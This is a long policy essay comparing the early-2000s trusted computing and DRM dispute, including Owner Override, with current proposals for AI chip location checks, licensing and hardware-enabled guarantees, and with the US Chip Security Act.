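# Lessons of the trusted computing and DRM dispute for the governance of AI chips

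## The dispute over trusted computing and the case each side made

Trusted computing is a family of PC designs from the early 2000s in which hardware protects cryptographic keys, records which software the machine has started, and can prove that record to someone else over a network. Current proposals to make AI chips report their location, or stop working without a licence, depend on the same kind of proof. The PC designs set off a long public argument over what happens when a machine's owner and the person asking for the proof want different things.

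In 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which became the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) in 2003. The consortium specified a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), for PC makers to put on the motherboard. In June 2002, Microsoft announced a larger scheme of its own for Windows, called Palladium and later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). Critics tended to treat the chip and the Windows scheme as one thing, and part of the dispute was over whether they should.

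### What the hardware does

Suppose a film studio is willing to send a film to people's PCs, but only to those running a player that blocks copying.

The studio needs to know what a PC is running, and the record of that begins when the owner presses the power button. Built-in firmware computes a hash of the next program in line: a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anybody has altered even one character. The firmware passes the hash to the TPM and only then starts the program, which does the same for its successor, and so on up through the operating system to the player. The TPM folds each hash into a running value that it keeps in a Platform Configuration Register:

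*new register value = hash(old register value, new measurement)*

Software can add to this chain but cannot set the register to a value of its choosing, and only a restart clears the registers that record start-up. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they started, so a modified player produces a different value. The chip does not check whether the value is acceptable, and it neither runs nor blocks any program.

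Sealed storage uses the number on the machine itself. The player gives the TPM the key that decrypts the film, and the TPM encrypts that key and releases it only when the registers hold the same values as before. If the owner starts the PC with a different operating system or an altered player, the film stays encrypted. The same feature would keep a virus from opening a private diary.

These measures protect a film once it is on the PC. Before sending the film, the studio's server uses remote attestation to check a machine it has never dealt with. The server sends the PC a fresh random number, and the TPM returns a signed report containing that number and its register values. The TPM signs with a key that a manufacturer or another certifier has vouched for as belonging to a genuine TPM. The random number stops the PC from replaying an old report. The server checks the signature, compares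 the values with its list of approved players, and sends the film if they match. The PC's owner can refuse to give a report but cannot give a false one.

Microsoft's plan also included memory curtaining and secure input and output. Memory curtaining would keep every other program, even the operating system, out of the player's memory. Secure input and output would protect data passing from the keyboard to the program and from the program to the screen. Without these features, an owner could pass the studio server's check with an approved player and then copy the film out of memory as it played.

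### The critics' case

The best-known critic was Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) argued that machines built to the TCG specification would be more trustworthy to software firms and the content industry, but less trustworthy to the people who bought them. Control of a PC would pass from its owner to whoever wrote the software it was running. In his example, a device playing Disney's *Snow White* follows a policy downloaded from a server, and whoever controls the server writes the policy. Disney might charge a dollar for each viewing, require particular hardware, or restrict viewing to a certain part of the world.

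Anderson, who also worked on the economics of security, worried more about lock-in than about film copying, and thought that Microsoft stood to gain most from it. In 2003 a law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office had to install a rival, retrain its staff and convert its files. Once it held protected documents from a thousand clients, it would also need a signed certificate from each client before it could move those files. He wrote that economists value a software business at roughly what it would cost all its customers to leave, so an incumbent in a mature market has a strong incentive to raise that cost. European law let competitors try to reverse engineer a file format, but they would fail without the keys.

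Anderson also feared censorship. Publishers would want every player to download a blacklist of pirated songs from time to time. He expected police forces, libel claimants and finally dictators to ask for additions to it, until a secret police could punish the author of a leaflet by deleting everything she had ever written, wherever it was stored. An owner could always turn the chip off, but she would then lose the keys to her files and her bank account. He warned that by 2008 the consequences of turning it off might be intolerable.

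Much of this is a forecast about application software. A TPM does not delete anything itself, so a word processor would obey a blacklist only if its publisher had built in that function. The hardware would limit the owner's ability to remove the function, or switch to another program, and still open the files. The harm would depend on how aggressively publishers used this power, and Anderson was guessing about that.

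Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, made a more careful case two months later in *Trusted Computing* (2003). He first corrected errors that other critics had spread. The new PCs would run existing software, including Linux, and neither design required a machine to reject "bad" programs or contained a mechanism for spying on users. He accepted memory curtaining, secure input and output, and sealed storage as real improvements in security, although he noted that sealed storage could make lock-in worse. He objected to remote attestation because it reports the truth about a machine even when the report harms its owner.

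Schoen argued that PC owners normally benefit when outsiders cannot tell what software their machines run. In 2003 some banks said they required Microsoft's browser, and customers with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Microsoft's. The programmers of Samba, a free file server, had worked out how Windows file servers communicate, so companies could replace Windows servers with Samba. Both depended on there being no way to check, from the other end of the connection, which program was running. Attestation would let a bank or a software publisher check, and turn away anyone with the wrong program. It was also the "linchpin" of digital rights management (DRM), which enforces a publisher's limits on machines the publisher does not own. Without attestation, a studio could never be sure that a viewer had not replaced the restrictive player with an ordinary one.

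Schoen's *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), a response to a draft Intel policy, borrowed an analogy from the economist Thomas Schelling. A secret ballot protects voters from bribes and threats because they cannot prove how they voted. Schoen argued that PC owners had enjoyed the same protection by accident, and that attestation would remove it.

### The defenders' answer

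David Safford, a researcher at IBM, had a TPM running under both Windows and Linux. His paper *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) replied to an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ and to two other critics, Lucky Green and Bill Arbaugh. He defended only the chip, not Palladium or DRM. In his personal opinion, DRM was "stupid" because it could never work and took away rights that consumers already had.

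Safford had the stronger case on how the chip worked. Anderson had written that it took control of the PC at start-up and checked hardware against an approved list and software against a list of revoked serial numbers. Safford answered that the chip executes nothing, that no such lists existed in the specification or in any product, and that TCPA did not certify code. An owner could disable the chip in the PC's settings or, on IBM's machines, unplug it. By August 2003 Anderson's FAQ described the chip as passive, though it presented this as a change of design. The FAQ now placed both lists in Microsoft's part of the system.

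Safford's main argument was that a tool should not be blamed for how people use it. Governments had wanted to ban encryption because terrorists could use it, but people had recognised that encryption protects good and bad data alike. He argued that the same was true of the TPM, which protects both good and bad applications. As evidence that the TPM was not intended for DRM, he pointed out that its designers had not tried to make it withstand an owner with laboratory equipment. A serious DRM system would need to do so, because the owner is the person it must be secured against.

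The comparison with encryption is weaker than it looks, because encryption helps whoever holds the key to keep something private, whereas attestation gives a stranger reliable knowledge of somebody else's machine. Safford said little about attestation except that most applications did not need to prove anything to a third party. DRM was only one use of the chip, as he said, but TCPA's own white paper of January 2000, which Schoen quoted in his comments to Intel, gave almost exactly the film studio's case as an example. In it, a service provider queries a subscriber's PC before delivering content and makes the final decision about whether to trust it.

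A pseudonymous blogger defended attestation itself. Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) praised Schoen for avoiding what it called the lies of other critics, but objected that he assumed the same online services would exist with and without attestation. A studio that cannot protect its films may offer none, the blogger argued, so the fair comparison is between many services with conditions attached and few services without them. The report added that if the conditions were as bad as critics feared, some competitor would do well by dropping them. The blogger also thought Schoen had blamed the wrong feature for lock-in, since sealed storage ties a file to the program that made it. This seems right for files, but attestation is the more direct cause in the cases of Samba and the bank's website, where the problem is that a server refuses access.

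### Owner Override

Schoen wanted to keep attestation but repair it, and had been working on his proposal, Owner Override, for a year. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) carried an early sketch. Under Owner Override, an owner physically present at the machine can order it to issue any attestation she chooses, true or not. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* explains that the TPM would sign a report as if its registers held values the owner had picked. The film studio's server would receive a valid report that the PC was running an approved player when it was running something else, and could not tell that the report was false.

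The override changes an attestation from certifying that the software is what the report describes, as in TCG's design, to certifying that nobody has changed the software without the owner's knowledge. A virus cannot press a key at the keyboard, so a bank could still learn that an intruder had tampered with a customer's PC. A company could still police its employees' work computers, because the company owns them.

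Schoen acknowledged that his proposal would remove the foundation for DRM. Game companies could not use attestation to stop cheating, and projects that distribute calculations to volunteers' PCs could not trust the results, because each depends on trusting a computer while distrusting its owner. Policies meant to protect people from their own mistakes would remain hard to enforce. He argued that this was acceptable because PCs had never offered any of these things, so nobody would lose anything they already had.

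Schoen (2003) conceded a further difficulty that December in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. An intruder who controlled a customer's PC might send the bank a clean report from a different machine, which the intruder owned and could therefore use to falsify the report. The bank would need a separate way to know which TPM belonged to which customer. A corporate IT manager already knows this, but a bank with millions of customers would have to collect the information, and Schoen was not sure that the extra work was avoidable.

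Unlimited Freedom considered the proposal incoherent, like repairing certificates by letting anyone forge them, and preferred removing attestation. The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold argued in *Owner Override* that a publisher could evade the override by using sealed storage to hide a shared secret inside its own program and then communicating only with programs that had the secret. He added that the override would disable every service that has to guard against dishonest users, and that in some countries the law against circumventing copy protection might forbid it. Bechtold proposed keeping attestations truthful and regulating how recipients used them. AOL, for example, could reject an insecure messaging program but not a secure one from Yahoo. He acknowledged a weakness in this approach, since a company can nearly always find a security reason for shutting out a rival.

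*Owner Override III* (Bechtold 2004) describes a compromise that Klaus Kursawe and Christian Stüble proposed. The owner could send a false report, but the true one would be attached, encrypted so that only the TPM's manufacturer could read it. A bank would have to serve a customer whatever software she used. If she later sued over a loss, the court could have the true report decrypted, and she would bear the loss if she had been using an unsupported program. Bechtold doubted that this would satisfy a service that needs the true report before it provides anything, and the film studio is such a service.

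The only account of Safford's reaction is second-hand. In the Slashdot discussion of Schoen's *EFF Position on Trusted Computing* (2003), a commenter called Alsee reported e-mailing Safford a similar proposal that January. According to Alsee, Safford's only objection was that a laptop thief could use the override too. Alsee replied that a password would solve that problem, and that Safford had said elsewhere that the chip was never meant to resist someone with physical possession of the machine.

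The manufacturers did not take the idea up. Schoen wrote that no vendor had shown much interest, though some had reasonably asked how to design an override that fraudsters could not talk people into using. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) offered guidance instead. Its *TCG Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles (Best Practices)* lists owner control among its goals, and a 2004 draft conceded that the technology might "significantly alter the balance of power" in favour of those who own data. The draft condemned coercing people to use the chip, except where coercion was appropriate. In *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, Schoen (2004) objected that this exception was broad enough for a whole industry to use, and that TCG had no means of enforcing the principles. A Stanford CIS (2005) commentary was more favourable, and called the published document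 probably the best that a consortium with TCG's structure could agree on.

### What happened next

Microsoft never shipped Palladium as it had described it. In 2004, after software firms objected to rewriting their programs for it, the company said it would rework the design. In 2007 it instead shipped Windows Vista with BitLocker, which encrypts the disk and uses the TPM to seal the key. Safford had defended this use of the TPM all along.

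The chip itself spread slowly and quietly. The US Defense Department began requiring it in new computers in 2007, and Microsoft made TPM 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11 in 2021. As Anderson had predicted, its functions have moved inside the main processor in many PCs. He had also said that an attacker might read data passing between the processor and the chip, which Safford denied. Safford was right that the TPM's private keys never leave it unencrypted, but a key that the TPM unseals must travel to the processor, and researchers have since read BitLocker keys off the wiring of laptops with separate chips.

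Anderson's darker forecasts for the PC mostly failed. In 2008 an owner could switch off the TPM and hardly notice. Microsoft published the format of its Office documents instead of locking it, and Linux runs on machines with TPMs. By 2009 Apple was selling its whole music catalogue without copy protection. Other predictions came true without the TPM. People who stop paying for a streaming service lose their music, because the service closes the account. Anderson had also said that electronic books could be unpublished. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle readers after finding that the seller had no right to the book. Amazon could do this because the Kindles carried out commands from its server.

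DRM was also built into other hardware. To meet the studios' requirements for high-quality streams, manufacturers added protected areas to phone and television processors and encrypted the links between player and screen, with systems such as Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady managing the keys. On the PC, only the Ultra HD Blu-ray disc came close to Anderson's Disney example. It officially played only on machines with an Intel feature called SGX. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors starting in 2021, so newer PCs could not play the discs.

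On phones, Schoen's narrower prediction has held up best. An Android app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone is running a version of Android that Google has certified, and Apple offers developers a comparable check called App Attest. Some banking apps will not run on phones whose owners have installed GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android focused on security. This is Schoen's example of the bank and the browser, except that the customer can no longer pretend to be using approved software. Anderson had expected application developers to gain power, but on phones much of it has gone to Google and Apple, which run the platforms. Resistance worked on the open web. In 2023 Google engineers proposed letting websites request a similar attestation from browsers, and Google withdrew the proposal that November after rival browser makers and many developers objected.

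Unlimited Freedom had guessed that attestation would be among the last parts of trusted computing to arrive, because it needs a large system of certificates. This was a good guess for home PCs, where attestation eventually arrived through games, one of the uses that Schoen had admitted his override would rule out. Riot Games requires a TPM for players of *Valorant* on Windows 11. In 2025, Activision began having a remote server verify a PC's start-up record before letting the player into *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*.

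## The case for controls on AI chips and what its authors say about trusted computing

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, which data centres use to train and run AI models, to China. A year later it began to require licences for exports to dozens of other countries where dealers might pass the chips on to China. Officials have no dependable way to find out where a chip goes after it is exported, and a small group of researchers has proposed building a location check into the chip.

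### Why advocates want checks in the chip

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an example of what existing controls miss. A shell company in Malaysia bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler behind it put them in a local data centre for inspectors to find, then sent them to China after the inspection. Exporters have to check buyers against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of blacklisted organisations, but anyone can set up a new company within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. The inspection in Malaysia did not help either, because it showed only where the chips were that day.

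CNAS also considers the controls too blunt. Officials cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers, so they require a licence for every chip above a certain performance. This burdens harmless customers and gives foreign firms a reason to design American parts out of their products. The rules must also keep widening, because better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less hardware. Built-in checks could allow more trade. The Commerce Department might approve sales to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates by default if the chips can verify their location, and refuse them by default if they cannot.

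Unlimited Freedom defended attestation in much the same way in 2003, by comparing a conditional service with no service at all. The argument depends on the claim that the seller would otherwise refuse. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that governments might need extremely high confidence in the checks before rolling back existing controls. They find it more plausible that checks would stop the controls from spreading to more countries.

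Advocates also hope to make agreements between states verifiable. States that compete over AI will not limit themselves unless they can see that their rivals are doing the same, but foreign inspectors in a data centre could learn the secrets the states are competing over. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, doubt that all the major powers would trust the same inspector. A chip might instead sign a statement that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, and reveal nothing else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think the most distinctive advantages of their design lie in verifying international agreements.

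The case for treaties rests on much less evidence than the case about smuggling. Smuggling is happening, but no treaty limits AI training. Petrie and colleagues describe the risks such a treaty would address as speculative to varying degrees. They add that simpler methods, such as inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, might work if the states trusted each other enough.

### Location verification

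A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so:

*greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from the server to the chip and back, or 5 milliseconds each way, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables wind and equipment takes time to respond. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the worst.

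CNAS imagines a server in Australia checking the location of chips sold to Indonesia. Darwin is about 2,700 km from Jakarta and 4,100 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A reply within 40 milliseconds would mean the chip was less than 4,000 km from Darwin, and therefore outside China. A chip in Jakarta could meet that limit with about 13 milliseconds to spare for indirect cable routes.

Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, though, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a direct radio link could in principle be 1,500 km away and still answer within 10 milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues would use many servers and repeated measurements to counter such tricks. A nearer server also leaves less room for error.

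Location checks depend on the simplest form of attestation, in which a chip uses a signature to prove its identity but not what software it is running. Without the signature, any computer in Jakarta could reply in place of a chip in Shanghai. CNAS counts location checks among the mechanisms that chipmakers could introduce immediately. It thinks Nvidia's attestation software for the H100 may already have the core function, and cites an estimate that a software version of the checks would cost less than $1 million. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can now verify a chip's location, and the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips.

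The key is the weak point, because an owner who extracted it could load it into another chip in a permitted country, which would then respond in the smuggled chip's place. CNAS notes that Nvidia does not claim to protect the H100 generation against sophisticated physical attacks.

### Offline licensing

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, another American think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe how this could work. The licence is a small file that permits a fixed amount of computation. A regulator or other issuer signs it, and the chip checks the signature with a key held in memory that the owner cannot alter. A meter on the chip then counts the computation, for instance in clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads another licence. Each licence carries the chip's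 identification number, so it works only on that chip, and a serial number higher than the previous licence's, so the owner cannot use it twice.

The licence has to expire because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. They call a licence that covers all use "effectively a remote off-switch". CNAS denies that licensing implies an ability to shut chips down at will, and does not advocate such an ability. These descriptions can both be right, because an issuer cannot stop a chip in the middle of a licence but can decline to renew it. The shorter the licence, the closer this comes to being able to shut the chip down at will.

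A chip can check a licence without attestation, because the issuer is proving something to the chip rather than the chip to the issuer. Attestation becomes relevant when the owner asks for the next licence. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that renewal could depend on auditors receiving evidence that the owner had followed the rules, and CNAS would combine licences with location checks. The film studio's server likewise checked the PC's report before sending the film.

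### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues developed the most ambitious design, which they call flexHEG, in work for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could read it. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, sensors set off a circuit that erases the keys and can also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. That circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely.

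Suppose two governments agree on a limit to the computation used to train a model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip contributes and attaches a signed receipt to the result. Other processors add up the receipts as the results come together, and at the end one of them signs a statement that the total is below the limit. The other government learns nothing else about the model. This goes further than attestation on the PC, where a TPM reports which software a machine has started, because a guarantee processor would report what the chips had done.

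The same processor could enforce the limit by blocking any operation that would exceed it. Petrie and colleagues allow for rules written by anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". An owner could accept a rule for a fixed period, during which she could not withdraw and others could verify her commitment. Alternatively, the processor could require new firmware at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip until the owner installed it. Whoever had the power to approve the firmware could then change the rules.

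David Dalrymple, who conceived the design and co-wrote the paper, originally wanted to limit that power. Chips would enforce the rules without reporting to anyone, and the rules would prevent later versions from adding such reports. The paper drops this plan as probably infeasible, at least at first. Somebody would have to define a "backdoor" or "phoning home" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one, in firmware that nobody could later correct. Early enclosures would also need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owned each chip and where it was.

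The full design will take time to deploy. Petrie and Aarne hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, but they estimated that chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adapting the firmware or the network card would be quicker but less secure. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* still described full chip-level governance as unavailable for most hardware.

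### What the advocates say about the earlier dispute

The primer from CNAS, the paper by O'Gara and colleagues and the flexHEG overview by Petrie and colleagues all discuss these mechanisms at length, but none mentions the trusted computing dispute or DRM. Three texts are too few to show what the whole field thinks, and these three are not fully independent. Petrie also co-wrote O'Gara's paper, and Aarne, Kulp and O'Gara commented on the primer. Still, all three texts touch on matters that Anderson, Schoen and Safford argued about.

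As evidence that built-in mechanisms are already common, the CNAS primer cites video games that use the TPM to prevent cheating, and the iPhone, on which people cannot install "unauthorized applications". CNAS praises Apple's security hardware for putting the customer's security and privacy first. Anderson would have pointed out that Apple decides which applications are authorised. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the earlier CNAS report that the primer summarises, likens a chip's operating licence to "the product licenses required to unlock proprietary software". CNAS is in effect comparing the chip licence to DRM, and it presents software licensing as a familiar precedent.

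The precedents show that engineers can build the functions, but not that the functions would withstand a hostile owner. CNAS accepts that commercial mechanisms need much stronger protection against well-resourced attackers with physical access to the hardware.

O'Gara and colleagues come closest to the old dispute, though they don't mention it. They write that work on chip security has largely aimed to protect users' secrets, whereas monitoring AI chips means that "the users themselves could be attackers". This "new paradigm", as they call it, may be new for data-centre chips, but DRM systems ordinarily treat users as possible attackers. Safford used this point in 2002 to distinguish the TPM from a serious DRM system, and by his test the AI chip designs belong with DRM.

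Some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips to train AI, in breach of the company's terms of service. In the same paper, O'Gara and colleagues suggest hardware checks could help Nvidia enforce those terms and keep its markets separate, which they see as a reason for chipmakers to want the checks. Anderson had warned that trusted computing could be used in much the same way on the PC.

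These authors do discuss the history of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls. A backdoor let government agencies listen once they had established their authority to do so. Worries about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept the chip from wide use. CNAS calls it "infamous" and admits that government-imposed hardware has a "checkered history". O'Gara and colleagues conclude that people will distrust anything that sounds similar, so a scheme without robust protections against abuse may fail too. They recommend, among other things, open-source designs and reports that the owner knows about and consents to.

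Openness addresses the complaint about the Clipper chip, which concerned government access to private conversations. It does less to address Schoen's objection, which was to truthful reports that cause harm rather than to spying. Consent helps only if the owner can realistically refuse, and an owner who needs a licence to keep a data centre running may not be able to.

Petrie and colleagues discuss abuse without mentioning Clipper or the PC. They acknowledge that a worldwide regime would have "significant potential for abuse", and consider a "bill of rights", a set of computations that a chip would always allow even if its licence lapsed. They also claim that chips that verify but enforce nothing "would not give states any coercive power that they did not already have". Schoen's comparison with the secret ballot counts against this claim, because a government can punish people for failing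 to prove what they computed only if such proof is possible. Petrie and colleagues answer that determined states can already achieve comprehensive surveillance by other means. That is a fair point about what states can do, but it leaves out how much cheaper and more reliable a signed report would be.

The advocates may have left out the PC because they have very different owners in mind. O'Gara and colleagues would confine monitoring to the highest-risk hardware and could exempt gaming chips. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and the companies that buy them in bulk can negotiate with Nvidia in a way that PC buyers could not with Microsoft. However, CNAS's earlier report allowed for some limited mechanisms on consumer graphics chips if the government came to control their export.

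In an April 2024 blog post on the CNAS report and RAND's paper, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) described the proposals as an "old solution" to a new problem and "conceptually very similar" to DRM in design, enforcement and implementation. His objections were mostly technical. He worried that the controls would fail, whereas Anderson and Schoen had worried mainly about what would happen if trusted computing worked. If a single software flaw affected every chip, one attack could defeat the whole system, so the design would have to force attackers to mount a separate, expensive attack on each chip. Rohlf noted that CNAS had reviewed the track record of similar technology and had cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which has largely held up. But he expected a state trying to evade export controls to spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

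## Owner control, privacy and the Chip Security Act

The proposals Rohlf criticised came from researchers. In May 2025, about a year after his post, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas turned the simplest of them, the location check, into a bill called the Chip Security Act (S.1705). A companion House bill, H.R.3447 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), followed on 15 May. It had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors, led by Bill Huizenga of Michigan.

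### What the Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' original text of the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Licensed exporters would have had to promptly report any credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. Commerce would then have spent up to a year studying stronger measures, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The department could have added measures to serve any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate.

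On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the bill, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the official count was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which tracks the bill. Commerce would have a year instead of 180 days and would no longer have to use location checks. It could choose any "chip security mechanism" that reliably showed whether someone had diverted a chip, including periodic on-site audits. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) nevertheless quotes one supporter, John Moolenaar, praising the bill for "implementing location verification".

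In June, Huizenga filed a similar text as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out the choices in more detail:

- audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic certification, by an American-headquartered company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
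- timed pings to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The June amendment is softer than the committee's text in at least one respect. The committee's text would have required Commerce to demand a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, whereas under the amendment Commerce "may" require one. The amendment also drops workload verification and the disabling of stolen chips from the list of subjects for study, although Commerce could still examine any other method it thought appropriate.

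Another clause addresses owners' worst fear by barring anyone from reading the amendment as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This is weaker than a ban, because the clause limits only what the amendment directs Commerce to do, and a neighbouring clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Commerce would keep any authority it already has under existing export law to demand a kill switch.

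The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk reported, and negotiators from both chambers then worked on a common text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, and its wording may differ from Huizenga's.

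The chip industry's main public objection has been that the checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

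A co-sponsor's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is better. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. The "untested" objection is harder to dismiss, since a check that works for a willing customer may fail against a smuggler. But it is weaker against the later texts than the first, because Commerce could use audits instead if pings proved unreliable.

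### Whether an optional check stays optional

The makers of trusted computing usually told worried owners that they could leave it switched off. This did not satisfy Schoen, who compared the choice with the secret ballot. If voters could choose to take home a signed receipt of their vote, an employer could ask to see it and would assume that anyone without one had voted against the employer's wishes. A PC owner who may decline to attest is in the same position. Schoen thought the TCG's later condemnation of coercion was unenforceable, and Anderson expected refusal to put owners at a greater disadvantage every year.

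In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers could choose to install to monitor the health and performance of their chips across data centres. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the software a condition of business for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are firms whose main business is renting out AI chips, and they depend heavily on Nvidia's. The software can track their processors for US government audits.

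Anderson and Schoen predicted this, but they expected publishers and banks to impose conditions for their own commercial reasons. Nvidia was probably acting at least partly under political pressure, since it announced its requirement three days before a Senate hearing on chip smuggling, when Congress was about to legislate. The Act would also weaken Unlimited Freedom's old reply that a competitor would do well by dropping unpopular conditions, because American rivals would have to obey it too and only foreign ones could drop them. Huizenga's amendment allows for foreign competition by requiring Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign chips have become, and by letting it waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American firms.

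Under the Act, Commerce would choose the mechanism for each region or company, and owners could not opt out. The closest precedent is the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, a bill that Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings of South Carolina introduced in March 2002. It would have banned the sale of almost any digital device without approved copy protection. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a standard, and if they failed, the Federal Communications Commission would have set one. Anderson nicknamed the TPM the "Fritz chip" after Hollings. Computer makers and consumer groups fought the bill, and it died in committee.

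Hollings's bill failed, whereas a House committee approved the Chip Security Act without a single vote against. One reason is that members of Congress will accept more inconvenience to keep chips from the Chinese military than to protect film studios. The burden also falls on different people. Hollings's bill would have changed the PC in every American home, but Huizenga's amendment exempts chips in the United States and any that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres. Many of those subject to the checks would be foreign companies, whose managers do not vote in American elections.

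The requirements may later extend beyond location. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and that licence would be checked before the chip could connect. One member's plan is far from becoming law, but a cloud company that installs tracking software now to keep buying chips would have little leverage to resist a licence requirement later, once those chips filled its data centres.

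### Whether the owner can keep the last word

Schoen's remedy for the PC was Owner Override, which would let an owner who is physically at the machine make it sign a false report. If AI chips with this override reported their own location, a company that had moved its chips from Singapore to Shenzhen could make them attest that they were still in Singapore.

A timed check would be harder to fool, because the server works out the distance from its own clock and no signature can make a signal travel faster than light. The company would instead need a machine left behind in Singapore to sign as if it were one of the missing chips. An override that allowed this would defeat the timed check just as completely. Schoen had conceded in 2003 that an intruder might fool a bank by sending a clean report from another machine. He saw this as a flaw to repair, since the bank and the PC's owner both wanted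 to keep the intruder out, but in the case of the chips the owner is the one trying to fool the check.

None of this contradicts Schoen, who admitted that his override would rule out any use that depends on distrusting the owner. He accepted the loss because PCs had never supported such uses. Data-centre chips have not supported them either, but their buyers start from a different legal position. A person who bought a PC in 2003 was free to run any browser on it, whereas a company that buys chips under an export licence never had the right to send them on to China, because the licence names a destination and a user.

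The owners of AI chips are also mostly companies, with lawyers and some bargaining power. Much of the case against attestation on the PC concerned readers, dissidents and bank customers, who had neither. But companies still have something to lose. Schoen's example of Samba concerned businesses that wanted to leave a dominant supplier, and a cloud company that must run Nvidia's software to get Nvidia's chips has a similar problem.

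A chip could support location checks and still leave its owner some control. A location check requires a truthful answer about which chip is replying, but no information about the model that chip is training. The chip could therefore hold its identity key where even the owner could not copy it, while an override let the owner falsify reports about software and workloads. This design would be adequate for the Act, at least in the June version, but useless for verifying the kind of treaty that Petrie and colleagues have in mind.

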